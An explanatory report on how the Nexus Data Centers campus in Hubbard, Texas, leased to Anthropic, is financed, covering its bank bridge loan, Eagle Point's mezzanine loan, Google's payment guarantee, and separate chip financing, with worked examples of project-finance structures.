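# How the Nexus Data Centers campus in Hubbard, Texas, leased to Anthropic, is financed

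## What is being built at Hubbard, and who are the parties?

The Hubbard campus is a data center complex under construction in Hill County, Texas, with its own gas-fired power plant. Nexus Data Centers, a young Texas developer, is building it for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. By August 2026 Nexus had arranged about $16 billion to pay for the first phase, according to TNW's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. About $15 billion of that comes from banks. The remaining $1.3 billion or so is a riskier loan, with the credit firm Eagle Point as the largest investor. Google has agreed to cover certain payments that Anthropic owes the project if Anthropic defaults. Most of the bank money is a short-term loan. Nexus planned to repay it by selling bonds, but the bond sale was delayed in October 2026.

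### The site and the buildings

Hubbard is a small city about 70 miles south of Dallas. The campus lies just outside it, between Highway 171 and County Road 3369. Accounts of its area differ. Eagle Point put it at about 2,900 acres in a March 2026 press release, and most later coverage repeats that number. The Financial Times reported 2,800 acres the same month, as relayed by Coinlive, while a local newspaper report, The Lakelander's *Commissioners approve Hubbard data center reinvestment zone* (2026), gave about 2,000. Nexus also holds land to the north for a second campus that it calls Bastion, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Nexus*. The larger figures may include that land, but this is a guess.

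Nexus told Hill County that it would build four data center buildings of 400,000 square feet each and a plant to power them. Site preparation began in November 2025. By the time Nexus registered the first two buildings with the state in June 2026, the planned size of each had grown to 491,378 square feet. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for Building 1 lists a cost of $400 million, a start date of January 6, 2026 and a completion date of October 29, 2027. The entry for Building 2 lists the same floor area and cost, with work running from June 30, 2026 to January 5, 2028. The department keeps this register to check that new buildings are accessible to disabled people, so the costs and dates are the owner's estimates and are less reliable than those in a construction contract. The tenant field on both pages reads "Not Assigned",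 although Anthropic had signed a lease by March. Nexus also answered "No" when asked whether the tenant provides the funds.

Four buildings at $400 million each come to $1.6 billion, a tenth of the money Nexus has arranged. The rest has to cover the power plant and, presumably, much of the electrical and cooling equipment and the interest accrued during construction. It does not have to cover the computer chips. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips that Anthropic plans to use at Hubbard, would support them through a separate financing, according to The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop*, which credits CNBC.

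Nexus at first sought a tax agreement with Hill County, proposing ten years of fixed payments in place of ordinary property tax. In February 2026 the county commissioners approved a reinvestment zone, which the law requires before an abatement. Residents objected at several meetings. In April Nexus withdrew the request without giving the county a reason (The Lakelander, *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations*, 2026). Unless the two sides reach a new agreement, the campus will owe county property tax without that relief, paid from the same income that must service the debt. The county also passed what appears to be the first data center moratorium by any Texas county. After a lawsuit, it replaced the moratorium in June with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026).

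Sources conflict on whether the plant has all its permits. Nexus told the county in February that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had issued permits for the plant, and in March it described the campus as "fully permitted". Baxtel lists the state air permit as pending. Nexus is in a better position to know, but it has an interest in presenting the project as permitted. A larger plant than the one Nexus first planned could also need a new permit.

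Both state registrations list the Nexus buildings at 357 HCR 3372, Hubbard, in Hill County. Some reposts of the Hubbard news mistakenly call the site "Goodnight", which is a different Texas project, funded by Google, with gas generation planned on site. *A New Google-Funded Data Center* places Goodnight in Armstrong County and identifies Crusoe as its developer.

### How large is it?

Published figures for the campus run from 500 megawatts (MW) to 7.7 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts), and they measure different things.

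The 500 MW figure comes from the Financial Times report of March 2026 and is the capacity then planned for the first phase, with a target of late 2026. The 600 MW figure is older and described the whole gas-powered campus. w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025) used it in December 2025, and w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026) still put the campus at "up to 600 MW" the following August. The 1.6 GW figure is the output of the power plant, not the electricity the computers draw. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026, which Reuters summarized in a story that Dunya News ran as *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026). The site might one day reach 7.7 GW. The $16 billion pays for the first phase only.

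A plant that runs without the grid needs spare generators, so some gap between output and demand is normal. But 1.6 GW is more than two and a half times 600 MW, and it seems more likely that the first phase grew than that the plant has so much spare capacity. The project tracker Cleanview lists Buildings 2 and 4 at 400 MW each. Four buildings of that size would use exactly 1.6 GW, and Anthropic has signed four data center leases. The match is only suggestive, since Cleanview may have got its figure by dividing the plant's output by four.

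The March timetable appears to conflict with the state filings. The Financial Times reported that the site would have 500 MW by the end of 2026, but the filings give a completion date ten months later for Building 1 and in January 2028 for Building 2. If the first phase does cover all four buildings, it will take longer still, because Cleanview expects Building 4 in 2029. Wording may explain part of the discrepancy. In Parameter's version of the March report, the site was to provide 500 MW "of power" by the end of 2026, and generators can be ready before the buildings they serve. Developers also often hand over large buildings in stages. Even so, in its own release that month, Eagle Point described only a path to power within 12 months, which would mean March 2027. The dates matter to lenders because a tenant normally starts paying rent when it takes over usable space, while interest runs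 from the day the borrower draws the money.

### The parties

Nexus is the developer and, through subsidiaries, the borrower. It is based in The Woodlands, near Houston, and its chief executive is Ivan Van der Walt. Hubbard is its first campus. Nexus describes its founders as infrastructure veterans. The company put the total value of the large projects they built earlier in their careers at $155 billion in December 2025 and $180 billion three months later. State filings name one subsidiary, Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC, as the owner. Another, Nexus Apex Holdings, took out earlier loans from Eagle Point.

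Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm founded in 2020 that invests in energy infrastructure, bought a stake in Nexus in December 2025. Nexus Data Centers' announcement, *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*, describes the investment as large and strategic but doesn't give the sum or the size of the stake.

Anthropic won a competitive process to become the campus's main tenant. Besides the four leases, it has contracted to buy electricity from the plant. Hubbard is one of many such commitments. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary data center leases, according to a report in The Information summarized in Texas Guardian's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

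Google guarantees some of Anthropic's payments and designed the chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) that Anthropic plans to run at Hubbard. It expects to receive about 20% of the data center and power project in return for its support. In March the Financial Times expected Google to make construction loans, but by the summer the plan was for banks to lend and for Google to guarantee payments by Anthropic, the tenant. TNW says Google is guaranteeing the senior debt, but the Journal, in a more detailed account, says it is guaranteeing Anthropic's lease and power payments, which are the income that supports the debt.

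Morgan Stanley leads the group of banks. Eagle Point, of Greenwich, Connecticut, is the largest of several investors in the $1.3 billion loan, though headlines credited it with lending the whole amount. It manages about $14 billion, which makes it mid-sized in a market where far larger asset managers do most of the big private deals. Broadcom's role is limited to the chips.

### The finance in miniature

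Suppose a developer wants to build one data hall and a small gas plant for $100 million. It sets up a separate company that owns only the hall, the plant and the contracts with the tenant. Lenders lend to that company and expect to be repaid from its income, an arrangement called project finance. If the project fails, the lenders can seize the hall and the plant, but they usually have no claim on the developer's other property.

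The tenant signs a lease and a power-purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant. The power is "behind the meter", meaning it is generated on site for the site's own use. Rent and power payments bring in $12 million a year and running costs are $4 million, which leaves $8 million for the people who put up the money.

A project's capital structure is all the debt and equity that pays for it, ranked by order of repayment. Senior debt is repaid first and is usually secured by the project's assets. Mezzanine debt ranks below it and earns more interest for the extra risk, and the owners' equity comes last. One way to arrange mezzanine debt is a HoldCo loan, made to a holding company that owns the project company. The holding company has no income until the project company has paid its own lenders, so the HoldCo lender is repaid after them. At Hubbard, "mezzanine"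 and "HoldCo" both describe the same $1.3 billion loan.

Lenders usually set interest by adding a spread to a reference rate such as SOFR, the US overnight secured lending rate. For example, if SOFR is 4%, senior lenders who add 2 percentage points would charge 6%, and a HoldCo lender who adds 8 would charge 12%.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Income in a normal year | Income if the tenant pays half | Proceeds if the project sells for $84m |
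|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior debt | $80m | 6% | $4.8m | $2.0m | $80m |
| HoldCo loan | $10m | 12% | $1.2m | nothing | $4m |
| Owners' equity | $10m | none | $2.0m | nothing | nothing |

If the tenant pays only half of what it owes, $2 million is left after running costs. The senior lenders are then $2.8 million short, and everyone below them gets nothing. A backstop is a guarantor's promise to make specified payments if the party that owes them does not. If a backstop covers the rent and power payments, the guarantor supplies the missing $6 million and everyone is paid as in a normal year.

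Real spreads can be much wider than these. One of Eagle Point's early loans to Nexus Apex Holdings carried interest at SOFR plus 11%, according to Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*. The debt was senior secured, but the campus had barely been started.

The hall earns no rent during construction, and the lenders face completion risk, which is the risk that the hall will finish late, cost more than planned or never open. The developer therefore wants all the money in place before it commits to build, a point known as the final investment decision. Eagle Point said the $1.3 billion loan brought Nexus to that point.

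Banks are often willing to take completion risk for a few years but would rather not hold the debt for twenty. So the $80 million in the example is a bridge loan, a short-term loan that longer-term debt is meant to replace. The banks may also offer a revolving credit facility, a credit line that the company can draw on, repay and draw on again up to a limit. The Hubbard bank package has both, including a $14 billion bridge loan.

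The tenant's payments cannot repay a bridge loan by the time it is due. Even if every dollar left after running costs went toward the $80 million, repayment would take ten years. The company therefore has to refinance, which means raising new debt, typically bonds, to pay off the old. If bond buyers want 9% by then, senior interest rises to $7.2 million a year. With the HoldCo lender's $1.2 million, the total is $8.4 million a year, which is more than the project earns even when the hall is finished and full and the tenant pays on time.

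Nexus was considering high-yield bonds for Hubbard and would have needed a credit rating first, according to TNW. A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, and it affects the interest rate that bond buyers demand. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Many cautious investors cannot hold much high-yield debt.

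### Why Nexus borrows against Anthropic's rent

An established developer can borrow against campuses that are already full and earning income. Nexus has no such campuses, and its land can secure only a small part of the borrowing it needs. The first loan it discussed with Eagle Point, in about September 2025, was for roughly $150 million against the Hubbard site, a hundredth of what the banks later agreed to provide. A half-built data center is also poor security, because it earns nothing and a buyer would have to pay to finish it.

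Once Anthropic has signed a lease committing it to pay for the buildings and the electricity, the lenders can estimate the project's income for years ahead and size the debt to fit, much as in the example. Nexus's short record then matters mainly for whether the campus gets built. The lenders depend on Anthropic's payments, and Anthropic is spending heavily to expand and has signed many other leases. Google's backstop partly reduces that risk. Reuters, citing the Journal, reported that the guarantees are limited to the minimum the lenders required to complete the financing.

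## How was the project funded before the banks lent?

Before the banks lent in the summer of 2026, Nexus paid for Hubbard with equity from its owners and expensive loans from Eagle Point. It had taken at least two of these loans by March, each for $100 million or more. Although the loans are small compared with $16 billion, Nexus got the first when it had land and plans but no announced tenant.

### A loan against land

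In about September 2025, Eagle Point and Nexus first discussed a loan of roughly $150 million, which was to be senior debt secured on the Hubbard land. 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the land as acquired by Nexus. If the purchase was already complete, the loan was a way to raise cash for the next stage of work, though some of the money may have gone to pay off any debt Nexus still had on the land.

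The $150 million loan comes to about $52,000 an acre if the site covers 2,900 acres, or $75,000 an acre if it covers 2,000, the local newspaper's figure. Texas farmland usually sells for much less. Even at $10,000 an acre, a high price for farmland, the larger site would sell for $29 million, less than a fifth of the loan. Eagle Point must therefore have valued the land as a site for a power plant and data center, or expected other collateral as well.

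Eagle Point, the lender, launched its infrastructure credit strategy only in 2025, mainly to make senior secured loans to mid-sized projects and businesses in the energy transition. Hubbard's plant burns gas, so it fits that category only loosely. Another of Eagle Point's infrastructure borrowers, the Texas solar and storage developer Heritage, borrowed $28.5 million, so Nexus was a large borrower by comparison from the start.

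Over the following months the two companies enlarged the financing and changed its structure several times, according to TNW. Eagle Point reported that, as of December 31, 2025, it held a loan to Nexus Apex Holdings, the Nexus subsidiary. It is unclear whether that loan was for the $150 million first discussed, because Eagle Point later described it only as "nine-figure", meaning at least $100 million but less than $1 billion.

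### Equity from Transition Equity Partners

Transition Equity Partners completed its investment in Nexus in December 2025, so the equity and the first Eagle Point loan probably arrived within about three months of each other, though it is uncertain which came first.

Equity suits this stage of a project better than debt. Nexus had no income, and equity investors don't have to be paid interest or repaid by a set date. Equity also protects the lender, because the owners take the first losses. The size of the investment is undisclosed. Transition Equity calls itself a mid-market firm, so a sum in the billions is unlikely, but the possible range is still very wide.

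In Nexus Data Centers' announcement, Van der Walt said the investment allowed the company to "lock in critical equipment" and speed up its work. He did not name the equipment, but it was most likely generating engines, since the campus depends on its own power plant. Nexus also announced a new chief financial officer, Brent Wahl, whose job would include strengthening its finances. His hiring suggests that Nexus planned to raise more than a land loan.

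It seems likely that Nexus used the early money to reserve engines with deposits, buy or pay down land, and cover permits, design and site preparation, leaving most of the construction cost for later lenders to finance. The money probably did not cover the whole power plant, because in December 2025 Nexus was planning a campus of up to 600 MW, and a gas plant of that size costs at least several hundred million dollars. Neither Nexus nor Eagle Point has published a breakdown.

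### Why engines and gas made the site worth lending on

In March 2026 Eagle Point announced the second of its two senior secured loans to Nexus Apex Holdings. The announcement did not name a tenant. It described a campus for "NeoCloud" companies, which rent out computing power for AI, and for very large, or hyperscale, data centers.

Nate Morse, who heads strategic credit at Eagle Point, based his case for lending on Nexus's access to power. He said the company's "control of scarce gas engines" and its sites with direct access to natural gas gave it a clear path to power within 12 months.

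A developer with money and a design can put up a data center building fairly quickly. Getting electricity often takes longer, because a large new user may wait years for a grid connection. A developer can avoid that wait by generating its own power, but it then needs engines and enough gas to run them, and it has to wait for the engines if manufacturers have sold their output well ahead. A site with engines on order and a pipeline close by can therefore open sooner than one without, and tenants short of computing power will pay for the time saved.

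This gave Eagle Point some protection even without a signed lease. It did not need to know who the tenant would be, as long as several companies were likely to want a site with early power. If Nexus failed, another developer might want the site for the same reason. Engines are also easier to sell than a half-finished building, because a buyer can install them elsewhere. Morse described the loans as "asset-backed" and said that his equipment finance team had helped assess them. This suggests that the collateral for at least one loan included engines, or rights to them, as well as the land.

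"Control" could mean that Nexus owned the engines outright, in which case Eagle Point could seize and sell them. It could also mean that Nexus had only placed an order and paid a deposit. Eagle Point's security would then be the right to take over that order, which is worth something only if the manufacturer allows the transfer and the new owner can pay the balance. The engines may also have been fewer than half of those the campus now needs, because Nexus appears to have enlarged its plans since then.

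Eagle Point may also have known more about the tenant than it announced. The Financial Times named Anthropic in the same month as the second loan, and a lender at that stage would normally ask about lease negotiations. The first loan is better evidence that Nexus could borrow against the engines and gas alone, because Eagle Point began work on it about six months earlier, though Nexus could already have been talking privately to possible tenants.

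### What the first loan cost

Octus found in a securities filing that the loan Eagle Point held at the end of 2025 charged three-month SOFR plus 11%, so its interest rate changes each quarter. Octus calls the holder Eagle Point Credit, which suggests it is Eagle Point Credit Company, a listed fund that the firm manages. Such funds list the amount, maturity and fair value of each loan they hold, but Octus reports only the interest rate.

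Three-month SOFR was about 3.65% at the end of December 2025, which puts the full rate at about 14.65%. On $150 million, a year's interest is:

$150 million × 14.65% = $22 million

The interest comes to about $60,000 a day, and Nexus has no rent coming in. Nexus could pay it from equity or from part of the loan set aside for interest. Lenders to projects at this stage also sometimes add unpaid interest to the debt. If Eagle Point did so every quarter and rates stayed the same, Nexus would owe about $173 million after a year. These figures apply the reported rate to the loan size first planned, which may differ from the final size, and exclude any upfront fees.

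One way to read an 11% spread is to ask how likely default would have to be before the loan paid no better than a safe investment at SOFR. Suppose that Eagle Point lends $1 for a year. If Nexus pays, Eagle Point receives about $1.15. If Nexus defaults, Eagle Point gets back only what it can recover from the collateral. The break-even chance of default depends on that recovery:

| Recovered per $1 lent | Chance of default at which the loan only matches SOFR |
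|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| 20 cents | 12% |
| 50 cents | 17% |
| 80 cents | 32% |

The price is evidence that the loan was risky, but Eagle Point presumably put the chance of default below these figures, since it lends to make a profit. Part of the spread would also have compensated it for arranging an unusual loan that was difficult to sell. Nexus was in a weak position to bargain because it had no finished campus and risked losing its place in the queue for engines if it couldn't pay in time.

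For a rough comparison with the fund's other investments, Eagle Point Credit Company put $100 million into new investments in the first quarter of 2026 at an average effective yield of 18.9%, according to JBizNews' *Full Transcript* (2026) of its earnings call. About two-thirds of its portfolio was in the equity of collateralized loan obligations, which are pools of company loans. Equity holders take the first losses when borrowers in the pool default. Nexus was paying about four percentage points less than the 18.9% average, on a loan that put Eagle Point first in line for repayment. That priority was worth less than usual because so little had been built at Hubbard for a lender to claim.

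In the March announcement, Eagle Point stressed its "conservative capital structure" and protection against losses. A careful lender can charge 14.65% if it lends much less than its collateral is worth and wants compensation for the risk of a long, difficult sale. But whether $150 million was well below the collateral's value depended on how a buyer would value a site with no tenant.

### What could Eagle Point have recovered without a tenant?

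If Nexus had found no tenant after a year, it would have owed about $172 million on a $150 million loan, with simple interest. Selling the land at the generous farmland price used above would have raised $29 million. To be repaid in full, Eagle Point would have needed the other $143 million to come from the engines, the permits and the work already done on the site, or from a buyer willing to pay a premium for all of them together.

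How much Eagle Point could have recovered without a tenant would have depended on why none came. If Nexus had managed the project badly or lost out to a rival site, other developers would still have needed power, so Eagle Point might have sold the whole site to one of them and recovered most or all of its money. A general fall in demand for AI computing would have been far worse, because the conditions that kept tenants away and made Nexus default would likely also have lowered the value of the engines and gas-connected land that Eagle Point held as collateral.

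Some of the spending had little resale value. A graded site can't be moved, engineering drawings for it are of little use elsewhere, and an air permit for a particular plant is of little use without that plant. The second loan would have added to the debt, but it would have added to the collateral only to the extent that Nexus spent the money on things Eagle Point could sell.

### Were the early loans repaid?

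The first loan may have lasted only a few months. On the same earnings call, Thomas Majewski, chief executive of Eagle Point Credit Company, said the fund had made an infrastructure loan or other investment in the fourth quarter and "realized" it four months later at an attractive return. He did not name the borrower. The investment almost certainly dates from 2025, not 2020 as the transcript has it, because Majewski presented it as a recent example and Eagle Point had no infrastructure credit strategy until 2025.

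The dates fit the first Nexus loan well. An investment made between October and December 2025 and held for four months would have ended between February and April 2026, and Eagle Point announced the second Nexus loan in March. The second loan could have been larger and repaid the first. Alternatively, the fund could have sold its investment, or the investment could have been in one of Eagle Point's other infrastructure borrowers. Four months of interest at 14.65% is just under 5% of the amount lent, so if this was the Nexus loan, the "attractive return" probably included fees or a charge for early repayment.

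When Eagle Point announced its $1.3 billion loan in August 2026, Van der Walt said the firm had backed the project across four financings. The two loans to Nexus Apex Holdings and the August loan account for three. The other was probably a loan made between March and August, when the first building was under construction and Nexus was still arranging the bank debt. Van der Walt may instead have counted an increase in an existing loan as a separate financing.

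Eagle Point is very unlikely to have kept a first claim on the Hubbard site once the banks lent, because banks providing about $15 billion of senior debt would normally insist on that claim. Nexus therefore had to repay any early loan still outstanding, or Eagle Point had to agree to be repaid after the banks. If the August loan replaced both of the loans announced by March, at least $200 million of the $1.3 billion went to repaying old debt rather than to construction.

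## How did a $5 billion plan become a $16 billion package?

In March 2026 the Financial Times put the cost of Hubbard's first phase at more than $5 billion. By the end of July Nexus was discussing $15 billion with banks, and in August a further loan brought the total to about $16 billion. The total most likely grew because the first phase got much bigger, since the amount of money per megawatt hardly changed. Nexus declined to comment in July and August, so this explanation is based on the reported terms.

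### The March plan

The Financial Times reported on Friday, March 27, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nexus had already begun construction with early debt from Eagle Point, that Anthropic had leased the site, and that banks were competing to lend.

The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push* relayed the remaining details as expectations: the first phase could cost more than $5 billion, the banks were to arrange their debt by mid-year, and Google would probably offer construction financing alongside them. Support from Alphabet, Google's parent company, was also expected to lower the cost of borrowing, but nobody gave figures for the saving or for the split between Google's money and the banks'.

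Accounts of the report differ on how firm Google's plan to lend was. According to telecomlive's *Google nears massive financing agreement for Anthropic’s 500-megawatt data center project*, Google expected to settle its backing within weeks, which "could include" construction loans. The Energy Mag described the loans as expected. By the summer, Octus used stronger wording, describing Google as "reportedly providing" construction financing, though its only source was still a report from March.

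### The bank terms reported in July

On July 30 the Wall Street Journal reported that a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was discussing about $15 billion of debt with Nexus. According to a Reuters summary published by Dunya News, the debt would consist of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility. The summary doesn't give the size of the revolving facility, but the other two figures imply roughly $1 billion.

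The bridge loan is the main source of construction money. Developers commonly use a revolving facility for needs that rise and fall, such as a supplier's deposit or a bill that arrives before the next installment of the bridge loan. Nexus may want it for the same reason, though its purpose at Hubbard has not been reported.

These were still proposed terms. CNBC confirmed the talks the same day, according to Tolomia's *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026). Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre* said an announcement could come as early as July 30, but on July 31 Proximo's *Nexus plans $15bn US data centre financing* (2026) still described the talks as advanced. btw.media pointed out that nobody had disclosed a signed agreement. Three weeks later, Bloomberg was still relying on an unnamed person for the size of the package.

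### When did the banks sign, and how much does each hold?

The banks probably signed between July 30 and August 19. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) cites an August 5 Financial Times report that they planned to refinance the debt on the bond market as soon as Nexus had drawn the loans. This suggests that Nexus had yet to draw all the money, but it does not prove that the banks had signed, because banks can plan a refinancing while they are still negotiating. By August 19 Eagle Point had announced that its loan completed the capital structure for the first phase. It could hardly have done so if $15 billion of the $16 billion was still under discussion.

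Morgan Stanley is the only bank named in the published accounts. TNW says "banks including Morgan Stanley" are leading the package, so at least one other bank probably shares the lead.

According to one unconfirmed report, seven banks are each lending about $2 billion for a year. This is plausible because seven such loans would add up to the $14 billion bridge loan, and a year is an ordinary term for a bridge. Octus expected new bonds or loans to repay the debt in the fall, and a one-year loan signed in August would give Nexus some extra months if that took longer. The report may originate with Bloomberg, but TNW and 金融界 both relay Bloomberg's August story, and neither gives the number of banks, their shares or the term. The seven-way split remains a reasonable guess until a lender or Bloomberg confirms it.

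### The mezzanine loan and the final investment decision

The last piece was a HoldCo loan of roughly $1.3 billion to a Nexus subsidiary, which closed shortly before August 19. Eagle Point called itself "a lead investor" in the loan, according to w.media, while Bloomberg's source said it was the largest. The other investors are unnamed. Making the whole loan itself would have taken about 9% of the money Eagle Point manages, which may be why it shared the lending.

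The HoldCo loan is only 8% of the total, but Nexus may have been unable to use the rest without it. Banks limit what they lend to a project, often to a share of its cost or a multiple of its expected income. The developer has to raise any remaining cost from its owners or from lenders willing to be repaid after the banks. Banks also commonly refuse to release construction money until the developer can show that the whole project is funded, because they don't want to be left with a half-built campus. Van der Walt, Nexus's chief executive, said that Eagle Point had helped complete the capital structure "at a critical moment", which would be consistent with a funding gap of this kind.

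Nexus made its final investment decision once the loan was in place. It had already started two buildings, presumably with the early loans and its owners' equity. Without the August financing, it would have had two unfinished buildings and no obvious way to pay for them.

Jennifer Powers, head of infrastructure credit at Eagle Point, said Nexus had reached the decision in less than a year. She was probably counting from about September 2025, when Eagle Point began work on its first loan.

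The package now has these layers, with the first to be repaid at the top:

| Rank | Layer | Who provides it | Size | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Bridge loan | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | $14bn | Short-term, with repayment planned from new bonds or loans; interest rate undisclosed |
| Senior | Revolving credit facility | The same bank group | About $1bn, by subtraction | Interest rate and term undisclosed |
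| Mezzanine | HoldCo loan | Eagle Point, as largest investor, and others | About $1.3bn | Closed in August 2026; interest rate and term undisclosed |
| Equity | Ownership of the project | Nexus and its backers; Google expects about 20% | Undisclosed | No fixed repayment |

The bank debt and the HoldCo loan total $16.3 billion, so the "$16 billion" in the headlines seems to be all debt. Any cash from the owners would add to that, so the first phase could cost more than $16 billion.

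### March and August compared

| | Reported on March 27 | Position by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than $5bn | About $16bn |
| What the amount measures | Expected cost of the first phase | Debt raised for the first phase |
| Scope | About 500 MW | Four leases and a 1.6 GW gas plant |
| Date for the bank debt | Mid-2026 | In talks on July 30; probably signed by August 19 |
| Date for the data center | 500 MW by late 2026 | First building in October 2027, second in January 2028 |
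| Expected or actual lenders | Google and a group of banks | Banks, Eagle Point and other mezzanine investors |
| Google's role | Construction loans, not yet settled | Guarantee of some of Anthropic's payments |

The bank debt arrived a month or two late, a small delay for a loan that had tripled in size in the meantime.

Google's role changed more. In July and August, Dunya News, Tolomia, TNW and Colliander all describe Google as providing guarantees while the banks lend the money. Only Octus differs, and it was repeating the March report. The bank debt and the HoldCo loan also add up to the full $16 billion, which leaves no room in the package for a loan from Google. Google might have lent Nexus money outside the package, in the spring for example, but none of the later coverage mentions such a loan. Google very probably never made the construction loans that the Financial Times expected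 in March.

### Why did the sum triple?

The March plan and the August package both work out to roughly $10 million per megawatt. The March plan was a little over $5 billion for about 500 MW, and the August package was $16.3 billion for a campus with a 1.6 GW power plant. The match is partly luck, because 500 MW was the planned capacity of the first phase, while 1.6 GW is the output of the power plant. But if the first phase were still 500 MW, Nexus would have borrowed about $33 million per megawatt.

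That would be very different from Anthropic's other sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) adds up the debt for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use. The total is $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW, or $10.6 million per megawatt. Abernathy has the least debt per megawatt, at about $7.7 million, and River Bend has the most, at about $13.3 million. Like the Hubbard package, these loans pay for the data centers and not the chips.

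The Hubbard financing also has to cover a power plant. Nexus has published no price for the plant, but at an assumed $2 million per megawatt it would cost $3.2 billion. The remaining $13.1 billion would build between 1,000 and 1,700 MW at the other sites' rates. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computers, so the campus would need more than that once cooling is included. The first phase has therefore probably at least doubled since March, though it is harder to establish which parts of it grew.

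Anthropic had signed four leases by the end of July, while accounts of the March report mention only that it had leased the site. It may have leased more space in between, or planned on four leases all along. By the summer, it could support a larger commitment. According to Epoch AI, its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

The July terms include a 1.6 GW power plant and Anthropic's contracts to buy its electricity. In December 2025, Nexus was planning a gas-powered campus of up to 600 MW. It is unclear whether the $5 billion plan in March included any power generation. Even if it included none, a $3.2 billion plant would explain less than a third of the $11 billion increase.

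The plant also makes the debt harder to arrange, because lenders have to judge both a power station and a data center, which can go wrong in different ways. According to 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*, Project Walleye, a Meta-led data center project with its own power supply, had to offer investors a higher return for this reason.

The package may have grown because it came to cover more buildings. The number planned for the campus does not seem to have changed, since Nexus was already describing four to Hill County when it sought a tax agreement early in the year. But the March phase could have covered only some of them, with the rest added by July.

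The March plan could also have covered all four buildings at much lower power, about 125 MW each. The tracker Cleanview now lists 400 MW each for two of them. Floor area per building grew by only 23%, so each square foot would have to take 2.6 times as much power. That would be a big redesign, though AI chips do use a lot of power in a small space. The 600 MW planned for the whole campus in December suggests a redesign, if Nexus already had four buildings in mind by then. Which explanation is right matters for the schedule, because equipping four buildings for more power would delay different parts of the work than adding buildings to the phase.

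Higher costs could explain some of the increase, but none of the coverage reports a cost overrun. Prices for engines, electrical equipment and labor may well have risen since March, but to explain the whole increase, they would have had to triple the bill in four months.

Some of the increase may come from differences in what the two figures include. A construction estimate can leave out interest, bank fees and the repayment of earlier loans, while a financing package normally has to cover them. The debt at Lake Mariner, another of the five sites, carries 7.75% interest. At that rate, a fully drawn $14 billion loan would cost about $1.1 billion a year in interest, though Nexus would pay less at first if it drew the loan in stages. The package total also includes the full limit of the revolving facility, which may never be fully used. Together these items could plausibly account for $2 billion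 or $3 billion of the $11 billion difference, but not all of it.

### The chips are outside the package

Tolomia reports that none of the $16 billion is meant to buy chips, which Anthropic has arranged to pay for through vendor financing with Broadcom. In vendor financing, a supplier helps its customer pay for the goods by lending the customer money or guaranteeing the customer's loans from others.

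The terms for Hubbard are unpublished, but Epoch AI has described in detail an earlier chip financing for Anthropic that Broadcom supported. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo. It uses the money to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. The investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, so the debt never greatly exceeds the collateral.

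If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Investors in the other $4.5 billion don't have this protection. As at Hubbard, outside investors supply the cash, and a company that profits from the chips takes on part of the risk that Anthropic won't pay.

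Epoch AI links this money to the five Fluidstack sites, which together have room for all the equipment, so it does not appear to be for Hubbard. Anthropic will probably need another deal for the Hubbard chips. That deal might come from the same source, since Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW of equipment by 2028, for Anthropic and other AI companies.

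At the existing deal's price of $34.5 billion per gigawatt, chips for 500 MW would cost about $17 billion, more than the whole Hubbard package, and chips for 1 GW would cost about twice as much as the package. These estimates are somewhat high because the $34.5 billion buys more than one gigawatt, but the chips would still be the larger expense.

It makes sense to borrow for the chips separately from the buildings and power plant because chips become outdated within a few years, while a building and a power plant can serve several generations of them. The chip lease lasts five years, for example, but Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten. Separate loans let the chip company's lenders require quick repayment without putting the building on the same schedule. They also limit what the Hubbard banks could seize if Anthropic defaulted. The banks could take the buildings and the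 plant, but the equipment inside would presumably belong to someone else or be collateral for other lenders.

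## What does Google guarantee, and what does it get in return?

Google guarantees part of what Anthropic owes at Hubbard for rent under its four leases and for electricity from the on-site gas plant. In return, Google expects to own about 20% of the project. These terms come from press reports, mainly the Wall Street Journal's of July 30, which do not include the contract. Google made similar guarantees at other data centers in 2025. Two of the owners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, described theirs in securities filings, which are the best guide to how the Hubbard guarantee might work.

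### Which payments does Google cover?

The Journal put the guaranteed payments at billions of dollars but gave no exact figure. One of its sources said Google gave only the minimum the banks needed to complete the financing, according to Yicai's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

A minimum of this kind is usually much less than the total the tenant will owe. In the $100 million example, the tenant pays $12 million a year, or $180 million over a 15-year lease, but the senior lenders have lent only $80 million. They want enough of the tenant's payments guaranteed to get that $80 million back with interest, and they have little reason to insist on the rest.

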